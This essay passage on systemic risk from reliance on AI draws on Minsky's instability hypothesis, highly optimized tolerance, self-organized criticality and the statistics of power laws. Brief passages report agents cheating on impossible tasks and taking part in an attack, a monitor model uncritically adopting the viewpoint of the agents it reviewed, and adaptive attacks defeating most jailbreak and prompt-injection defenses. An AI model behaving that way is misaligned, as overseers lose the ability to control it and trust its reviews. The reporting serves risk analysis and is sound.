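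Dulac and colleagues regard coupling as a design choice, since simpler and looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow partly agrees. He notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled after new rules on separation and routes, and that Canadian nuclear reactors are reportedly safer than American ones but much less efficient. A firm might keep a tighter design to avoid that loss of efficiency, especially if its competitors keep theirs. Sometimes a firm doesn't control the pace. Making defensive software wait for approval, for example, may only give an attacker more time.

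Elsewhere, a short delay can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a faulty agent takes ten harmful actions a second and its supervisors need five minutes to notice and stop it. If its actions take effect at once, 3,000 do so before the supervisors stop it. If each action first waits five minutes in a queue that the supervisors can see, they can cancel all of them. Releasing the actions in batches every ten minutes is less effective. The supervisors can still cancel every action if the fault starts in the first half of the interval, but if it starts later, up to 3,000 actions take effect when the batch is released. The average is 750 if the fault is equally likely to start at any moment.

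A delay helps only if someone uses it. Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half between the first e-mail and the opening of the market, and OpenAI had more than three weeks between the June 27 alert and its discovery of the link to Hugging Face. AI monitors may not resolve Perrow's dilemma about central and local control, even though they could watch every agent and respond immediately. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used to analyze the incident, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model.

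## Does a long run without failures make reliance on AI more dangerous?

Knight Capital left unused code on its servers for nine years, and nothing happened in that time to give anyone a reason to remove it. The economist Hyman Minsky thought that quiet years have a similar effect on whole economies, because people gradually take risks they would once have avoided. His paper *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992) sorts borrowers by how much of their debt payments they can make from income. A hedge borrower can pay both the interest and the part of the loan that is due. A speculative borrower can pay only the interest, and needs a new loan whenever an old one falls due. A Ponzi borrower can't pay all the interest, and has to borrow more or sell assets.

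For example, suppose that three firms each earn 10 a year, pay 6% interest and owe a tenth of their debt each year.

| Debt | Interest due | Repayment due | What an income of 10 covers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 5 | Both | Hedge |
| 150 | 9 | 15 | Interest only | Speculative |
| 200 | 12 | 20 | Neither | Ponzi |

Just after a crisis, lenders remember their losses and lend mostly to firms like the first. Over the next few good years, borrowers repay their loans, and the firms that borrowed most grow fastest. Lenders relax their terms, more firms borrow like the second and third, and their purchases push up asset prices, which makes the loans look safe. A small change can then cause trouble. If the interest rate rises to 8%, the second firm owes 12 in interest and becomes a Ponzi borrower without having borrowed more, while the first can still pay everything it owes. If many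 firms have to sell assets at once, prices fall and force further sales. Minsky concluded that an economy can produce crises without any outside shock.

### Why lower risk can lead to more borrowing

Minsky's account is easiest to believe if people become too optimistic. Brunnermeier and Sannikov reached a related result in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014) with investors who understand the risks they face. In their model, crises still happen when outside risk is very low, which they call the volatility paradox. As they explained in a 2012 version of the paper, this happens because investors take on more leverage when outside risk is low.

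A much simpler rule than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank wants to survive a fall in prices twice as large as the usual yearly swing. If the usual swing is 5%, it can hold assets worth ten times its own money. If the swing shrinks to 2.5%, the same rule allows twenty times. By its own measure, the bank is as safe as before. But an unusual fall of 8% would once have cost it 80% of its own money, and now bankrupts it.

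Forced sales become more dangerous too. As before, the early falls in price grow if *k*(*L* − 1) is more than 1, where *k* is the price's response to sales and *L* is the leverage. Suppose *k* is 0.08. When halving the outside risk raises the leverage from ten to twenty, *k*(*L* − 1) rises from 0.72 to 1.52, so the market amplifies shocks that it used to dampen.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov also found that financial contracts that help investors share risk can lead to higher leverage and more frequent crises. A safety measure can therefore lose some of its benefit when people respond by taking more risk.

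### Do crises follow quiet years?

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested this using share prices from 60 countries and a list of 259 banking crises. The share prices went back to 1800 for Britain and the United States, and the combined data covered about 3,700 country-years. For each country, they measured volatility (how much monthly returns varied over a year) and compared it with a trend estimated from past data only.

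Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. When volatility had been 1% below its trend over the previous five years, a crisis was 1.01% more likely. This figure is presumably in percentage points, which would make the effect large, because a typical OECD country in the database used had a banking crisis only once every 37 years, or about 2.7% a year. Averaging over one, two or ten years gave smaller effects of 0.64%, 0.68% and 0.84%. Danielsson and colleagues think that calm has to last a few years before people change their expectations, and that after much longer people are used to it and stop adding risk.

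They also found evidence for the steps in between. After long calm periods, lending grew too fast in data from 37 countries since the 1960s, and financial firms' leverage rose in data from 31 countries since the 1980s.

This is much better evidence than 2008 alone, but it doesn't prove that calm causes crises. Something else, such as looser regulation, could make both markets calm and lending risky. Danielsson and colleagues also found weak signs that unusually high volatility precedes crises, and they could not rule out that its effect is as large as that of low volatility.

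### From borrowing to reliance

In the AI version of the argument, reliance takes the place of debt. When an AI service works well for a year, its users trust it more, so they check fewer of its answers, give it more of their work and stop practicing that work themselves. Failures become rarer, but each one does more damage because users are less able to cope.

Checking a model's answers less as it becomes more reliable can be sensible. Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and always catches an error, and an uncaught error costs $500. Checking is worthwhile if more than one answer in 500 is wrong. If a model gets one in 100 wrong, its users should check everything, and no errors get through. If a new version gets only one in 1,000 wrong, they should stop checking, and one error in every 1,000 answers gets through. Their cost per 1,000 answers falls from $1,000 for checks to $500 for the uncaught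 error. But the better model has led to more uncaught errors, and if many firms use it, they may all have the same ones.

Outages do more harm when staff are out of practice. Suppose an office could do all its work by hand when it adopted AI, and loses 3% of its remaining ability each month that the AI works. After 36 months without a failure, it can do about a third of the work by hand. Suppose also that all failures last equally long and that each one prompts the office to retrain its staff completely. The table shows the results over nine years.

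| Time between failures | Work the office can still do | Work lost in each failure | Total over nine years | Total if harm grows with the square of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69% | 31% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 33% | 67% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 9 years | 4% | 96% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The totals add up the share of work lost in each failure, where 1 means all of it. If harm is proportional to lost work, which would be about right for an office that can catch up later, rarer failures always do less total harm, even though each one is worse. The last column assumes that losing twice as much work does four times the harm, as might happen if other hospitals can take some of a hospital's patients but not most of them. Then failures every three years do more total harm than failures every year. Failures every nine years do less than failures every three, because the office cannot lose more than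 all of its work. So a better record can make reliance more dangerous over some range, if harm grows fast enough with the size of a failure. Nobody has measured the 3% for a real office.

### Do people stop watching and lose their skills?

Psychologists call people's tendency to watch a reliable machine less closely than they should automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. People missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This supports the first part of the argument, although an experiment that lasted hours can't show how years of reliable operation would affect people's attention.

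Complacency makes people worse at checking a machine while it is running, whereas deskilling makes them worse at doing the work without it. The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark likely growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centers used it only on some days, so the researchers could see how the same doctors did without it.

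In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In a similar period afterward, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations without the tool, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them look for growths.

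However, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Even on days with the tool, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it, though the difference could be chance. A change in patients or working conditions could explain both declines. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, thought the heavier workload might be to blame (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

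Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but did not know how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the time spent looking could have a large effect. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not fall.

Later studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

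| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. But the estimate is not very precise, and for the experienced group it is consistent with a drop of about five percentage points.

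Both studies could also be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the tool is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI permanently, but less so for one that has a sudden outage, where staff would still have the habits they formed with the tool.

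Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 examinations over three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others did not change significantly. But the doctors also gained experience over those three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Together, these studies give weak support to the claim that AI erodes skills. They also don't test it where the danger should be greatest, among people who no longer practice the skills themselves. The Polish and Japanese doctors still did many examinations without AI. A better test would follow people who had used AI for all their work for several years and then lost it without warning.

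### When does reliance fall due?

A hospital whose staff could do all its work without AI is a little like a hedge borrower. If they could handle only emergencies, it is more like a speculative borrower, because it depends on the service coming back soon. A speculative borrower has to refinance by a set date, and a lender may refuse, but the hospital never has to prove that it could manage without AI, so its managers may not know which type it is.

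Something else would therefore have to expose the danger of relying on AI. A provider might withdraw a model or raise its price, or someone might discover that a model has been making the same mistake for years. A long outage could also do it. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the Reuters reporters Milliken and Seers write that in November 2026 the Bank warned financial firms not to depend on one provider of critical software, and pointed to recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. A short outage wouldn't show whether staff could do their work by hand for a month, because they may just put it off until the service returns.

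Lost skills also don't spread between institutions the way forced sales do. When one hospital's staff get out of practice, the staff at the next hospital are no worse. The danger to the system comes from many customers relying on the same provider, because a long failure there would leave them all working without it at once, including those that had planned to borrow staff from one another.

Users can also set a date themselves by working without AI one day a month and recording what goes wrong. In the example with the 3% monthly loss, the office would never fall below 97% if each such day fully restored its staff's skills, which is a generous assumption. The Polish doctors had far more practice, so if they did get worse, one day a month would not be enough.

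### The borrowing behind the AI boom

The companies that build AI have debts that fall due. According to Milliken and Seers, the Bank of England expected hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The Bank called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. It also thought share prices still looked "stretched" and depended heavily on AI companies making the profits investors expected.

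Financing is circular when companies fund their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests 10 in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports 10 in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer. High valuations add to the risk. Suppose investors would normally pay 20 times a company's yearly profit, but pay 40 times because they expect that profit to double. If they stop expecting growth, the company loses half its value even if its profit stays the same, and it may find it harder to borrow or to invest in others.

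Supervisors can't tell which of Minsky's types these companies are from the total amount of debt. They also need to know each borrower's income and when its debts fall due, which opaque financing makes harder. A hyperscaler with large profits from advertising or ordinary cloud services may be a hedge borrower even if its AI business loses money. A company that borrows to build one data center and rents it to one AI developer could be a speculative borrower, or become a Ponzi borrower if the developer stops paying. Higher interest rates could also move a company from one type to the next, and the Bank said that global borrowing costs had risen.

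The boom fits Minsky's account of borrowing better than his account of calm, because the Bank was describing a period of war in the Middle East and rising inflation. The Business Times version of the Reuters story adds that worries about AI and technology companies had lowered the main share indices by around 4–6% in three months. It is mildly reassuring that the effects on other markets had been limited so far, but a fall of this size is a weak test of what would happen if lenders refused to renew the debt.

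If they did refuse, this could also harm people who have never lent to an AI company or owned its shares. A provider that can't renew its loans may have to raise its prices, cut its computing capacity or close a service. The lenders' decision would then determine when customers had to find out how much of the work they could still do themselves.

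## Does tuning a system for expected shocks expose it to unexpected ones?

Spare staff and manual procedures cost money every day, and a firm whose AI works well may go for years without needing them. Its managers may sensibly decide to spend the money on more frequent problems. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle developed a theory of such choices called highly optimized tolerance. Their paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* argues that tuning a system for certain hazards makes it very good at withstanding them, but also very sensitive to design flaws and to hazards nobody expected.

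Their example is a forest on a square grid. Each square has a tree or is empty, and a spark burns the tree it hits along with every tree connected to it. If the owner plants trees at random, more trees are better only up to a point. Once they fill more than about 59% of a large grid, most of them form one connected mass that a single spark can destroy.

An owner who knows where sparks usually fall can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. She puts many firebreaks where sparks are common, so that fires there stay small, and few where sparks are rare. On a 32-by-32 grid, Carlson and Doyle found layouts that left trees standing on an average of over 90% of the squares after a spark.

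These layouts have weaknesses that a random forest lacks. If sparks start to fall evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because most sparks now land in the large patches. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also join two patches. If one patch covers 1% of the forest and the other 30%, a spark in the small patch, where sparks are frequent, now burns 31% of the forest. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not a realistic picture of any forest.

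### How to divide ten units of protection

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, turned the forest into a general problem of dividing limited resources among possible shocks. Shock *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and spending *r<sub>i</sub>* on protection against it limits the loss to *l<sub>i</sub>*. If we leave out some constants,

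*l<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−β</sup>,

where β measures how quickly more protection reduces the loss. The aim is to make the expected loss, Σ*p<sub>i</sub>l<sub>i</sub>*, as small as possible when the total protection Σ*r<sub>i</sub>* is fixed at *R*.

At the best split, a little more protection must be worth the same against every shock, since otherwise the owner could gain by moving some. One more small unit against shock *i* reduces the expected loss by β*p<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−β−1</sup> per unit. Setting this equal for all shocks gives

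*r<sub>i</sub>* ∝ *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>.

Putting this into the formula for the loss gives a power law between probability and size:

*p<sub>i</sub>* ∝ *l<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−(1+1/β)</sup>.

With β = 1, a shock that is 100 times rarer gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage. The large losses come from rare shocks because the owner chose to protect less against them.

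For example, suppose β = 1, *R* = 10 and two shocks have probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01. The square roots are 0.9 and 0.1, so the best split is 9 and 1. The expected loss is 0.81/9 + 0.01/1 = 0.10. If the two probabilities swap and the owner doesn't move protection, the expected loss rises to 0.81. With an even split, it is 0.164 both before and after the swap.

| Protection against each shock | Expected loss as planned | Expected loss after the swap |
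|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 7.5 and 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.164 | 0.164 |

The tuned split of 9 and 1 is still better than an even division if the chance of a swap is below 9%. But the owner could also choose the split in the middle row, which gives up about 0.01 in normal times and reduces the loss after a swap by more than half.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found a similar trade-off in the forest model. They gave large fires extra weight when choosing the layout. On a 128 by 128 grid, this made the largest fires much rarer and lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 when large fires were weighted more heavily. They expected this design to cope better with changed sparks and faulty firebreaks too, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test that. They also noted that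 the same approach could reduce yield more in other models.

A swap is a fairly mild surprise because the owner had at least some protection against both shocks. The owner allocates nothing to a shock that is missing from the list. Doyle and Carlson give new viruses and invasive species as examples of hazards that existing defenses may not work against at all.

The power law that the theory predicts is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem. Doyle and Carlson found that it matched the sizes of 4,284 fires on US wildlife lands well, but they acknowledge that fires in forests without human intervention seem to follow much the same pattern. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, show that the predicted exponent also depends on how densely the designer places the barriers. *Re-inventing Willis* criticizes the theory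 for deriving its power law by assuming others, such as the one that links loss to protection. Other processes can also produce heavy tails, including self-organized criticality, which needs no designer. A better test of whether a system is highly tuned is to change its conditions slightly and see whether its performance collapses.

### Models trained for known tests and attacks

An AI developer also has to divide limited resources. Training examples and testing time used for common requests, popular benchmarks and known attacks can't be used for anything else. In the allocation model, *p<sub>i</sub>* is how often a type of request occurs, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the effort put into it and *l<sub>i</sub>* is the harm from the AI system's errors on it.

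Changes in conditions can make language models perform worse. Swapped colors did so in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, as did misleading comments in the simulated market of Ross and colleagues.

Defenses against attacks on AI models can also do much worse under conditions their developers did not test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examined 12 published defenses against attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules or to hide malicious instructions in its input. Most of the defenses' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

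The allocation model helps explain why attacks are worse than accidents. A random shock usually hits where the owner has put most of the protection. An attacker who knows the 9-and-1 split will always choose the less protected side and cause a loss of 1, compared with 0.2 under an even split. With an attacker, the probability of each shock depends on the defenses, whereas the basic model treats it as fixed.

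However, a gap between expected and unexpected conditions doesn't prove that tuning caused it. Suppose a developer starts with 1 unit of protection against each of the two shocks and adds 8 against the common one. The expected loss falls from 0.82 to 0.10. If the two shocks then swap frequencies, the expected loss is 0.81, still slightly below the original 0.82. The developer has neglected the rare shock but hasn't made it more dangerous. To find a real trade-off, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after tuning, under conditions the developer had not prepared for. None of the three studies does this.

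The Hugging Face incident may involve a trade-off in training the main model to be persistent, as OpenAI had done. Persistence helps when a task is hard but possible, but it may also have led agents with impossible tasks to look for ways to cheat. Running a less persistent version of the model on the same tasks would show how much the training contributed.

### Organizations that cut their spare capacity

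An organization can make a similar mistake if it looks only at its AI's average performance. Suppose an insurer's AI handles 1,000 claims a week and gets 99% of them right. If the errors are spread evenly, one employee may be able to fix the ten that occur each week. If the AI is instead perfect for 99 weeks and fails completely in the hundredth, the average is the same, but the insurer needs enough people to handle 1,000 claims that week. An insurer that keeps only the one employee needed for scattered errors has almost no protection against a complete failure.

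Whether to keep spare staff depends on how often the AI fails, which is hard to estimate when failures are rare. Suppose a spare employee costs $200 a day and prevents $10,000 of losses on a day when the AI is down. She is worth keeping if the AI is down on more than 2% of days. After 100 days without a failure, a manager might conclude that the risk is lower than that. But even if the AI failed on 2% of days, there would be a 13% chance of 100 days in a row without a failure. Doyle and Carlson warn that mistakes about small probabilities are especially dangerous, because systems have the least protection against rare shocks.

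A manufacturer whose AI predicts demand well can hold less stock and may decide that it needs only one supplier for a part. This saves money when customers' orders vary in ways the AI can predict, but it leaves the manufacturer worse off if the supplier's factory burns down, because it then has little stock and no other supplier. Fallback procedures are even easier to neglect than spare stock and second suppliers. If nobody has updated the paper forms since the firm changed its products, the procedure may no longer work.

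Protection can also weaken the parts it protects. When a biological system corrects errors in its components, there is less pressure on the components to work well, and Frank (2023) argues in *Robustness and complexity* that they may become less reliable. Something similar could happen if an AI system quietly corrected mistakes in suppliers' invoices. The firm using it would stop complaining, and the suppliers would have less reason to be careful. The analogy is limited because firms can record the corrections and send them back to the suppliers, while evolution has no equivalent process.

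### Is fragility always conserved?

If every gain against one shock had to cause an equal loss against another, tuning would only move fragility around. Something close to this is a theorem in feedback control, where a controller measures a system's errors and corrects them. Let *S*(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. A value below 1 means that feedback reduces the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that it makes the disturbance worse. The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that, under certain conditions,

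∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ln|*S*(ω)| dω = 0.

If a controller halves disturbances across a band of frequencies 10 units wide, it has to amplify disturbances at other frequencies. It could double them across another band of the same width, or increase them by about 10% across a band 70 units wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. Spreading the amplification thinly is often impractical because the controller would have to respond to very high frequencies.

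*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the conditions under which the total is zero. The system must be linear, meaning that its response is proportional to the disturbance, and its properties can't change over time. The controller and the system it controls must be stable without feedback, and their combined response must fall at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency at high frequencies. If the system is unstable without feedback, the total is positive and the amplification outweighs the reduction. But in one of the paper's examples, the response falls more slowly and the total is −π/2, so feedback reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them. Even for linear systems, then, fragility is conserved only under particular conditions. *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Iglesias and Zang, 2002) extends the result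 to some nonlinear systems, but it still concerns feedback, not every kind of design.

A limit on what a controller can do isn't necessarily a limit on what a designer can do. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain this with a person balancing a stick on one hand. For a light stick, if she looks high enough up it, the worst amplification of errors in what she sees is at least

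e<sup>τ√(*g*/*l*)</sup>,

where τ is her reaction delay, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is the stick's effective length. With a typical delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum is about 2.6 for an effective length of 1 meter and 6.5 for 25 centimeters. No amount of skill can beat it, but using a longer stick lowers it. So would a shorter delay. At 0.15 seconds, the minimum for the longer stick is about 1.6.

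No such theorem covers language models or organizations in general, and nobody has identified a quantity that they must conserve. The literature on complex systems describes a looser pattern. The abstract of *Complexity and robustness* (2002) calls complex structure and "robust yet fragile" behavior "inevitably intertwined". Alderson and Doyle's *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010) says only that complexity added for robustness can create new fragility. *Degeneracy*, a 2010 paper on biological systems, says that new components sometimes bring new weaknesses.

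The allocation model shows why the pattern has exceptions. If total protection is fixed and the owner has already found the best split, more protection against one shock means less against the other. If the owner has 16.4 units instead of 10, an even split gives an expected loss of 0.10 whether or not the probabilities swap. Flexible resources can do better without more units. If all 10 units can protect against either shock and the two shocks never happen together, the expected loss is 0.082 in both cases. Employees who can do several jobs are one such resource, although they can't do all of them at once.

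Broader training can have a similar effect on AI models. Developers often make image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately distorted images, but this tends to cause more errors on ordinary ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues added a large number of unlabeled images to the training, and the classifiers made fewer errors on both ordinary and distorted images than with distorted images alone. But they tested the classifiers on the same kinds of distortion used in training, so the result doesn't show how well the classifiers would handle a new kind.

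## Do heavy-tailed losses mean that a system is near a critical point?

In Carlson and Doyle's model, the fires have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are far more common than under a bell curve, because an owner chose where to put the firebreaks. An older theory explains heavy tails without an owner's choices. In *Self-Organized Criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) argued that many systems move by themselves to a critical point, where a small disturbance may die out at once or spread through the whole system. If AI services behaved like this, a long record of small failures would give little reason to rule out a huge one, because the same kind of fault could cause either.

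Their best-known example is a model of a sandpile. Each square of a grid has a number that represents the local slope. If the number rises above a threshold, say 3, the square topples, losing 4 and adding 1 to each of its four neighbors. A neighbor that was already at 3 then topples too, and the avalanche continues until every square is stable. Anything that passes over the edge of the grid disappears.

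Bak and colleagues started with a pile that was much too steep, let it collapse until it came to rest, and then disturbed single squares of the grid. The avalanches came in all sizes up to the limit set by the grid. On a 50-by-50 grid, avalanches of a given size were about ten times as common as those ten times larger. This pattern is a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size.

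In the usual version of the model, sand is added one grain at a time, and only after the last avalanche has ended. Physicists call this slow driving. New grains make the pile steeper, while large avalanches carry sand over the edge and make it flatter. According to *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015), this feedback may be what keeps the pile near its critical point without anyone tuning it. Most squares are not about to topple, and the average value is 2.125, well below 3.

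### Blackouts in North America

Power grids are the best-studied technological case. Carreras, Newman and colleagues examined 15 years of North American blackouts in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System* (2004). Blackout sizes had a heavy tail, and blackouts far apart in time were moderately correlated. Avalanches in a sandpile model showed similar patterns.

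Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, proposed that two opposing pressures push a power grid toward a critical point, as they did in a computer model. While blackouts are rare, demand grows and companies save money by using their lines more fully, so spare capacity shrinks. When a heavily loaded line fails, its power moves to other lines, which are then more likely to fail. After a blackout, engineers upgrade the grid and restore some of the spare capacity.

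Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, extended the data to 22 years, from 1984 to 2006. They estimated the tail exponent α, which describes how quickly large events become rarer. The share of blackouts larger than *x* falls as

*x*<sup>−α</sup>,

so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

| Grid | α for power lost | Blackouts in the tail |
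|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 123 |
| Western part | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 102 |
| Eastern part | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 204 |

The power law fitted the eastern data poorly. Correlations over time, which could come from upgrades after past blackouts, were mild in the east and inconclusive in the west. This weakens the case for self-organization, since a heavy tail alone does not show that the grid corrects itself. The exponents don't match the theory closely either. One of Dobson and colleagues' grid models gives an α of about 0.6 for power lost, compared with about 1.0 in the North American data they cite.

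In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen questioned the sandpile comparison because the times between blackouts did not follow the pattern they expected of such a system. Carreras and colleagues replied that these times depend on what triggers blackouts, such as storms, not on how failures then spread. They found that random triggers whose rate changes slowly over the years fit the data.

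### Other ways to get a power law

Highly optimized tolerance can produce a power law, and so can simple growth. Suppose a fault affects one user at first, and the number of affected users doubles every hour until someone fixes it. If there is a 50% chance of a fix before each doubling, half of all faults reach at least 2 users, a quarter reach at least 4 and an eighth reach at least 8, so α is 1. If the chance of a fix is 75%, α is 2. Changing the chance changes α but still gives a power law, so the system doesn't have to be near a critical point.

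Mixing different kinds of failure can have the same effect. If a provider has a constant chance of fixing an outage and takes an hour on average, only about one outage in 8,000 lasts more than nine hours. Now suppose that many providers have equally many outages, but their repair rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of one per hour. The share of all outages that last more than *x* hours is then

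1/(1 + *x*),

so a tenth of them last more than nine hours. The slowest providers create the heavy tail.

Market shares may be the simplest explanation for heavy-tailed losses in AI. If a few models have most of the users and a faulty update affects everyone who uses a model, the sizes of failures will have a heavy tail even if no failure triggers another (a branching ratio of zero).

Blackout sizes in a dangerous grid may also not follow a power law. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) explain in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* that some models produce either very small blackouts or ones that hit a large part of the grid, with little in between. The pattern depends on how much overload the lines can tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. A grid that has had only small failures may therefore still be at risk of collapse.

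### How to test for a power law

Researchers used to look for power laws by plotting the data on logarithmic scales and fitting a straight line. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) showed that this method can give very inaccurate estimates. On simulated data with a true exponent α of 1.5, some versions of it gave about 0.5.

Their own procedure first estimates α and the size above which the power law holds. It then measures how far the data fall from the fitted curve and rejects the power law if data drawn from it would fit this badly less than 10% of the time. Finally, it checks whether another distribution fits better. An important alternative is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve.

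Clauset and colleagues applied these tests to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed, including California earthquakes and wildfires on US federal land. Of the 17 that passed, only the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick* gave truly convincing support. The blackout data covered 211 events from 1984 to 2002, but only 59 were in the tail. A power law fitted the number of customers affected, with an α of about 1.3, but the tests could not rule out a log-normal or even an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail. The choice of distribution matters because two curves that fit past blackouts can give very different odds of a blackout larger than any so far.

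A system can fail the test and still be critical. No avalanche can be larger than its sandpile, so even a critical system stops following the power law at the largest sizes. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with such a cutoff fitted both the earthquakes and the fires better than a pure power law did.

*Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) nevertheless counts all 24 data sets as cases of self-organized criticality, including the populations of US cities. Watkins and colleagues warn against inferring self-organized criticality from a power law alone. They also require power-law correlations across space and time, and signs that the system tunes itself to the critical point. They say that computer models support the core idea but that nobody has unambiguous evidence of it in nature.

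### What the exponent means for planning

A heavy tail makes past averages unreliable, whatever its cause. Suppose the smallest loss is 1 and α is 1. Half of all losses are then between 1 and 2, a quarter are between 2 and 4, and so on. Each group is half as common as the one before, but its losses are twice as large, so every group adds the same amount to the mean, which is infinite if losses have no upper limit. If α is 1.5, each group adds 71% as much as the one before, and the mean is 3. The variance depends on the squares of the losses, so it is infinite unless α is above 2.

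Average losses can mislead even though real losses have a limit. If α is 1 and no loss can exceed 1,000, the true mean is about 7.9. A firm that has had 20 failures has an 82% chance of never having lost more than 100 in a single failure. In that case, its average loss would typically be about 4.7, around 40% below the true mean.

Carreras and colleagues found this problem in the western grid. They estimated that blackouts of at least 100 megawatts there cut off about 1,500 megawatts on average. With about five such blackouts a year, the average for a single year would be within 500 megawatts of the true figure only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average only slightly more than half the time. They recommend showing the whole distribution instead of the mean.

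They also compared the total costs of medium and large blackouts, with 1,000 megawatts as the dividing line. If costs rise in proportion to the megawatts lost, large blackouts cost 2.7 times as much in total as medium ones. If costs rise with the megawatts lost raised to the power of 1.5, because large blackouts also last longer, the ratio is about 12. A company that judged its grid by how often blackouts occurred would miss most of this cost.

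### Why AI incident records are hard to use

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI is prone to rare, very large failures because many applications share the same models and AI is becoming part of other infrastructure. Their argument is plausible but qualitative, and they don't give a tail exponent.

To estimate a tail exponent α from cyber losses, cloud outages or AI incidents, researchers would need a list of every failure above some size. US power companies have to report blackouts that meet set criteria, such as cutting off more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. A list compiled from news stories has no such rule, and large failures are more likely to make the news. If the true α is 1.5 and each 100-fold increase in size makes a failure ten times as likely to be reported, the α estimated from the list would be only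 1.0, which would wrongly suggest an infinite mean. The bias can also go the other way if companies keep their largest losses secret.

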